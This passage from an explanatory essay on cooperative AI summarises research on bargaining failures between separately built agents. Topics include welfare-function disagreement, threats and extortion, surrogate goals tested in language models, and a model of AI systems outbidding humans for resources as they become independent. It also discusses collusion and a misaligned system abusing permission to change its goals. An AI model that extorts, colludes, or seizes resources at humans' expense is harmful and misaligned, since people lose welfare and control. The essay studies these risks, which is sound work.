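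If the owners swapped rules, A would ask for only 40 and B for only 24. The robots would avoid deadlock but waste part of the possible gain, since B could get 40 without A losing anything. Whenever two rules choose different efficient outcomes for two agents, the agents' demands clash if each follows the rule that favours it, and they ask for too little if each follows the other rule. Clashes are probably more common, because owners tend to find the rule that favours them fairer, as both companies did in Nalebuff's negotiation over ingredients.

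### Normative disagreement

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) raised this concern about AI agents that different developers train separately in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They describe each agent's idea of a good outcome by a *welfare function*, which assigns a number to every combination of payoffs. The sum, the product of gains and the smallest gain are examples. *Normative disagreement* arises when developers train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

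Some demands are unreasonable under any impartial welfare function. If two agents can get either (15, 10) or (1, 11), the second agent would be unreasonable to insist on (1, 11), which has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum. Other conflicts have an obvious solution. If the options are (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss gives both agents the same expected payoff without reducing the total. The difficult cases are asymmetric. Suppose two friends get (4, 1) if they both go to a Bach concert, (2, 2) if they both go to Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to different concerts. Maximising the sum selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss between the two concerts, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5).

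Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated version of this game and on a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Both players must step on a shared coin together to collect it, and it benefits one player more than the other. A player can collect an individual coin alone. An agent that maximises the sum of the players' rewards always goes for the shared coins. Under a welfare function that also penalises inequality, the less favoured player takes some individual coins as compensation. Each agent learned to cooperate according to its own welfare function and to punish a partner that seemed to defect.

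Agents trained separately usually still cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse if they had different ones. Stastny and colleagues scored how well the agents cooperated rather than counting failures. A score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. The table shows the scores in the asymmetric coin game.

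| Player 1 follows | Player 2 follows the sum | Player 2 dislikes inequality | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Dislike of inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mismatched pairs score 0.12 and 0.92, and the likely reason for the gap is the same as in the corridor. If the shared coins favour player 1, a player 2 that dislikes inequality takes individual coins to compensate. A player 1 that maximises the sum of utilities treats this as defection and punishes it. With the welfare functions swapped, player 1 would tolerate the compensation, but player 2 never takes it, so they don't clash.

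The agents that accept either welfare function are *norm-adaptive*. Such an agent has a list of welfare functions it accepts and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions on its list. In the mismatch that scored 0.12, making player 2 adaptive raised the score to 0.69, and making player 1 adaptive raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only if their lists had no welfare function in common.

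Flexibility also makes an agent exploitable, because a partner that accepts only one rule always gets that rule. The table shows this for the corridor, assuming that two flexible robots choose between the rules by tossing a fair coin.

| | B insists on 40 | B accepts either rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on 72** | (0, 0) | (72, 24) |
| **A accepts either rule** | (40, 40) | (56, 32) |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each owner does best by insisting if the other is flexible and being flexible if the other insists. In the equilibrium where both owners randomise, A's agent insists a quarter of the time and B's two sevenths of the time, so the agents deadlock on about 7 per cent of days.

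Stastny and colleagues show that equilibrium strategies can only partly solve this problem. If the egalitarian strategies form an equilibrium, A cannot get more than 40 by using its Kalai–Smorodinsky strategy against an egalitarian B. By the same argument, B cannot get more than 24. The mismatched pair therefore gets at most (40, 24), which wastes part of the possible gain. An agent that does better than this with partners who follow other rules is not playing an equilibrium strategy, and some partner can exploit it.

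Most of the language models later tested in *TERMS-Bench* nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but tended to give way to tough opponents, as this trade-off predicts.

### The same rule, different equilibria

Two developers can agree on a rule and still build agents that work badly together. Suppose both robots aim for (40, 40) by taking turns, but each expects to go first in the morning. Each treats the other's first move as a violation and blocks the corridor in return. Either robot would do well with a partner that expected to go second, and neither has a design fault that its developer could find by testing it alone. Because repeated games have so many equilibria, separately built agents can easily end up with strategies from different ones, and these may not work well together.

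This probably explains why the agents trained by Stastny and colleagues did slightly worse with separately trained partners even when both agents had the same welfare function. One of the team's learning algorithms, which had no explicit welfare function, settled on different efficient outcomes of the concert game in different training runs. Agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

Agents may also have different beliefs. Suppose A demands a payment of 9 and threatens to park in front of B's charger, which would cost A 2 and B 20. B should pay only if it thinks the chance that A is really committed to the threat is above 9/20, or 45 per cent. If A believes that B puts this chance at 60 per cent, A expects B to pay and commits itself. If B actually puts it at 20 per cent, B refuses and A carries out the threat. If A and B shared the same estimate, A would commit itself only when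 B would pay, so the threat would never be carried out.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and *conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation among agents that people want to compete, as in a market. The clash between 72 and 40 is a conflict. The two robots that both want to go first are in conflict too, but they have also failed to coordinate on a schedule, so the same deadlock can have either cause.

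Hammond and colleagues list social dilemmas, military uses, and coercion and extortion as the main settings for conflict. They treat private information and commitment problems, including threats and mistaken commitments, as separate factors that can lead to any of these failures. They argue that aligning every agent with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict, because the users' interests may differ. Because developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, Hammond and colleagues recommend testing how agents behave together. They also suggest research on ways to establish trust and on normative approaches to choosing an equilibrium.

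### Agreeing before deployment

The most direct remedy is for developers to agree in advance. A rule alone is not enough, as the two robots that both want to go first show. The developers also need to settle

- how to measure each agent's payoffs and what counts as the disagreement point;
- which joint plan the agents use if several satisfy the rule;
- how an agent recognises a violation and how severely it responds;
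- how the agents estimate facts that only one of them knows.

Such an agreement moves the dispute from the robots to their owners. A's owner would still prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B's owner the egalitarian rule. But the owners can talk for longer, and they may accept a common rule more easily because they may not know which side they will be on in future disputes. They could also limit the agreement to the most dangerous disputes. The agreement would still be vulnerable to misreported payoffs, and it would not cover agents whose developers never joined.

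If developers cannot agree on one rule, they can make their agents norm-adaptive and publish the list of rules each agent accepts. In the corridor, this helps only if the lists overlap, and each owner has a reason to shorten its own list. Some risk of failure remains, so making failure less harmful is also worthwhile.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the destruction of war without having to change their demands.

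DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, emphasises that the parties don't have to agree on what is fair. They must, however, commit to bargaining as if conflict were still as bad for them as before. Suppose the robots agree that if their demands clash, they will take turns for a quarter of the day and otherwise leave the corridor empty. A clash then gives them (10, 10) instead of (0, 0). If they treated (10, 10) as a new disagreement point, the Nash solution would move from (60, 30) to (55, 32.5), and A's owner would have a reason to reject the change. If they keep their original demands, the change matters only when talks fail, and both then gain 10.

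A *surrogate goal* applies this idea to threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces it to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017. Suppose B's owner makes B care as much about A standing idle in an empty bay as about A blocking the charger. If standing idle also lowers A's payoff by 2, A can threaten to stand idle instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B's owner loses nothing instead of 20. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this does not make A worse off, so A has no reason to resist it.

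A surrogate goal does not stop extortion, because B still gives in to A as often as before. It works only if A believes B has the new goal. If B cares equally about both outcomes, A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. B's owner can fix this by making B slightly more responsive to the harmless threat or slightly less responsive to the harmful one.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, with help from GPT-4, in which someone threatens the user. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spend money spreading damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model that follows the surrogate goal should give in to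 both threats equally often.

They compared simple instructions with two other approaches. One was to fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the desired responses. The other divided the task into three separate prompts:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If so, it rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. It responds to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original.

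The separation matters because a model with information that the threat was harmless might be less likely to give in. Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step method came a close second, and simple instructions did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, it changed the model's choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning.

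This is good evidence that developers can get a language model to behave as required, at least when it has only two possible responses. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. It also had no threatener that could choose between the two threats, so it does not show that other agents would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

### When agents would adopt them

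Agents may reject an improvement that benefits everyone if each fears that accepting it will weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem with agents that submit computer programs to act for them. Each program can read the other before it acts, but the agents may be wrong about which program the other will submit, so they can still make incompatible demands.

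DiGiovanni and colleagues add a *renegotiation* step to each agent's original program. It works as follows.

1. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
2. If the result is wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all of them at least as good for both agents. It can adjust this set to the other program.
3. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they keep to their original strategies.

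Agents are more likely to agree if each names a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. Each agent can include its favourite outcome along with others that are worse for itself but no better for its opponent. After a deadlock in the corridor, A could offer to accept any outcome that gives A at least 40 and B nothing. B could offer to accept any outcome that gives A exactly 40 and B anything from 0 to 40. The only outcome in both sets is 40 for A and 0 for B, which the robots can reach by letting A go first on a third of the days and both staying out of the corridor on the other days.

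In general, this procedure guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. A's lowest is 40, when the robots take turns, and B's is 0, when A goes first all day. The guarantee is worth nothing to B in a simple deadlock, but it would be worth much more if the robots collided whenever their demands clashed and each lost 50. Even then, the robots could miss the better outcomes on the efficient edge. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions.

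Those assumptions are demanding. The agents must know each other's payoffs, be able to verify each other's programs and make binding commitments independently. Each must also be certain that offering to renegotiate will not make the other bargain harder. An agent that expects neither to gain nor to lose from including the extra outcomes must still choose to include them. Countries could approximate such programs with laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones, but a trained neural network is much harder to verify than a short program.

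The assumption about harder bargaining is the most doubtful. Suppose A expects B to insist on 40 with probability q and otherwise to accept 24. Without the fallback, holding out for 72 gives A an average of 72(1 − q), while agreeing to take turns gives it 40, so A should hold out only if q is below 4/9. With the fallback of (40, 0), A gets 40 even if B insists, so holding out carries no risk and is better unless B is certain to insist. As a result, B may more often end up with 24 or with nothing.

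DiGiovanni calls this moral hazard and considers two conditions that might prevent it. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other agent had not taken part in the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* is stricter and requires the agent to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known the other would not. This agent meets only the weaker condition. It is still unclear which condition the agents need.

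DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw in the 2024 procedure, which offers the fallback even to an agent that has bargained harder because of it. Making the offer conditional may fix this, but nobody has yet confirmed that the proof would still work. Another problem is that an agent might respond to its opponent's use of such improvements without looking at the details of the opponent's program.

Earlier decisions could prevent these improvements even if capable agents would choose them. Two AI systems might each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either could check what the other had done. A developer might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval, which would rule out a surrogate goal if the humans could not be reached. An exception for that case would preserve the option, but it would need careful wording because a misaligned system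 could abuse any permission to change its goals.

### When one side needs the other less

Agents that agree on a rule can still reach an outcome that is bad for one of them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines the hope that humanity and a population of AI systems will keep needing each other, so that both stay better off than they would be alone. It treats each side as a single bargainer and applies the Nash solution, which guarantees humans only their disagreement payoff. This payoff can be lower than what they had before AI.

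In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. The AI's output is proportional to its own share, 1 − x, as long as humans get enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise, its output falls to a fraction θ of that amount. So θ measures how independent the AI is, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them at all.

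If talks fail, humans lose a fraction δ of their pre-AI payoff, either because of fighting or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI then keeps all the resources but gets no human help. An AI that cares only about its own output will therefore never give humans more than a share of 1 − θ.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands (s = 4), so humans need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that the AI needs humans to have at least a tenth, that humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if talks failed, and that both sides have equal bargaining power. The Nash solution then gives these results.

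| AI's independence, θ | Most the AI would give | Share humans get | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0% | No agreement | 0.32 |

At θ = 0.8, both sides prefer the agreement to a breakdown and no conflict takes place, but humans are worse off than before AI. No other bargaining rule could prevent this, because humans need 25 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before, and the AI would refuse to give them more than 20 per cent.

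The table omits the AI's total output because a more capable AI produces more both with and without an agreement, and the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of its payoff. Capability still matters because Mohseni assumes that it makes the AI more independent and a stronger bargainer, and makes conflict more harmful to humans. The potential harm lowers the human payoff even if nobody fights. At θ = 0.5, humans get 0.76 if they would lose nothing when talks failed and 0.55 if they would lose everything. Even if the AI depends on humans completely, their payoff falls towards 0.33, the value of the tenth that the AI needs them to have, as its bargaining power approaches the maximum. Stronger language models had a similar advantage over weaker ones in negotiation experiments, although those involved no threat of force.

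Humans also have leverage if they can harm the AI when bargaining breaks down. When θ = 1, they can stay as well off as before only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what the AI would produce on its own. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows.

Without leverage, humans depend on how much the AI cares about them. Let α be the weight the AI gives to the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own output. If the AI would produce κ with all the resources and no longer needs humans, then for humans to stay above their pre-AI payoff, α must be at least

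κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63),

where x_h is the share humans need, here a quarter. This is about 0.80 for κ = 10 and 0.98 for κ = 100. The numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 as κ grows if the human share x_h stays the same. If human productivity grows as fast as the AI's, x_h shrinks in proportion and the required weight stops rising.

Mohseni's conclusion depends on several unproven assumptions. An AI might remain dependent on human work, have goals that it can satisfy with limited resources, or leave humans alone if talks fail. In the last case δ is 0, and humans keep what they had before. The AI's output also jumps once humans get enough resources, so Nash's axioms don't apply directly, and using the Nash product is a modelling choice. But the limit of 1 − θ on what an uncaring AI would give does not depend on that choice.

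Treating humanity as one bargainer probably makes the results too optimistic about how most people would fare. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A group that alone controls something essential, such as chips, can keep its leverage, but it doesn't have to share the benefits with everyone else.

Humans may be well off while an AI still needs them but expect worse terms later. They may therefore halt its development while they still can, even if continuing could have made both sides better off. The AI could prevent this by committing to future terms, but only if those terms could still be enforced once it was much more capable. Mohseni recommends establishing such commitments while humans can still halt its development, because the AI would have more power over the terms of any later agreement.
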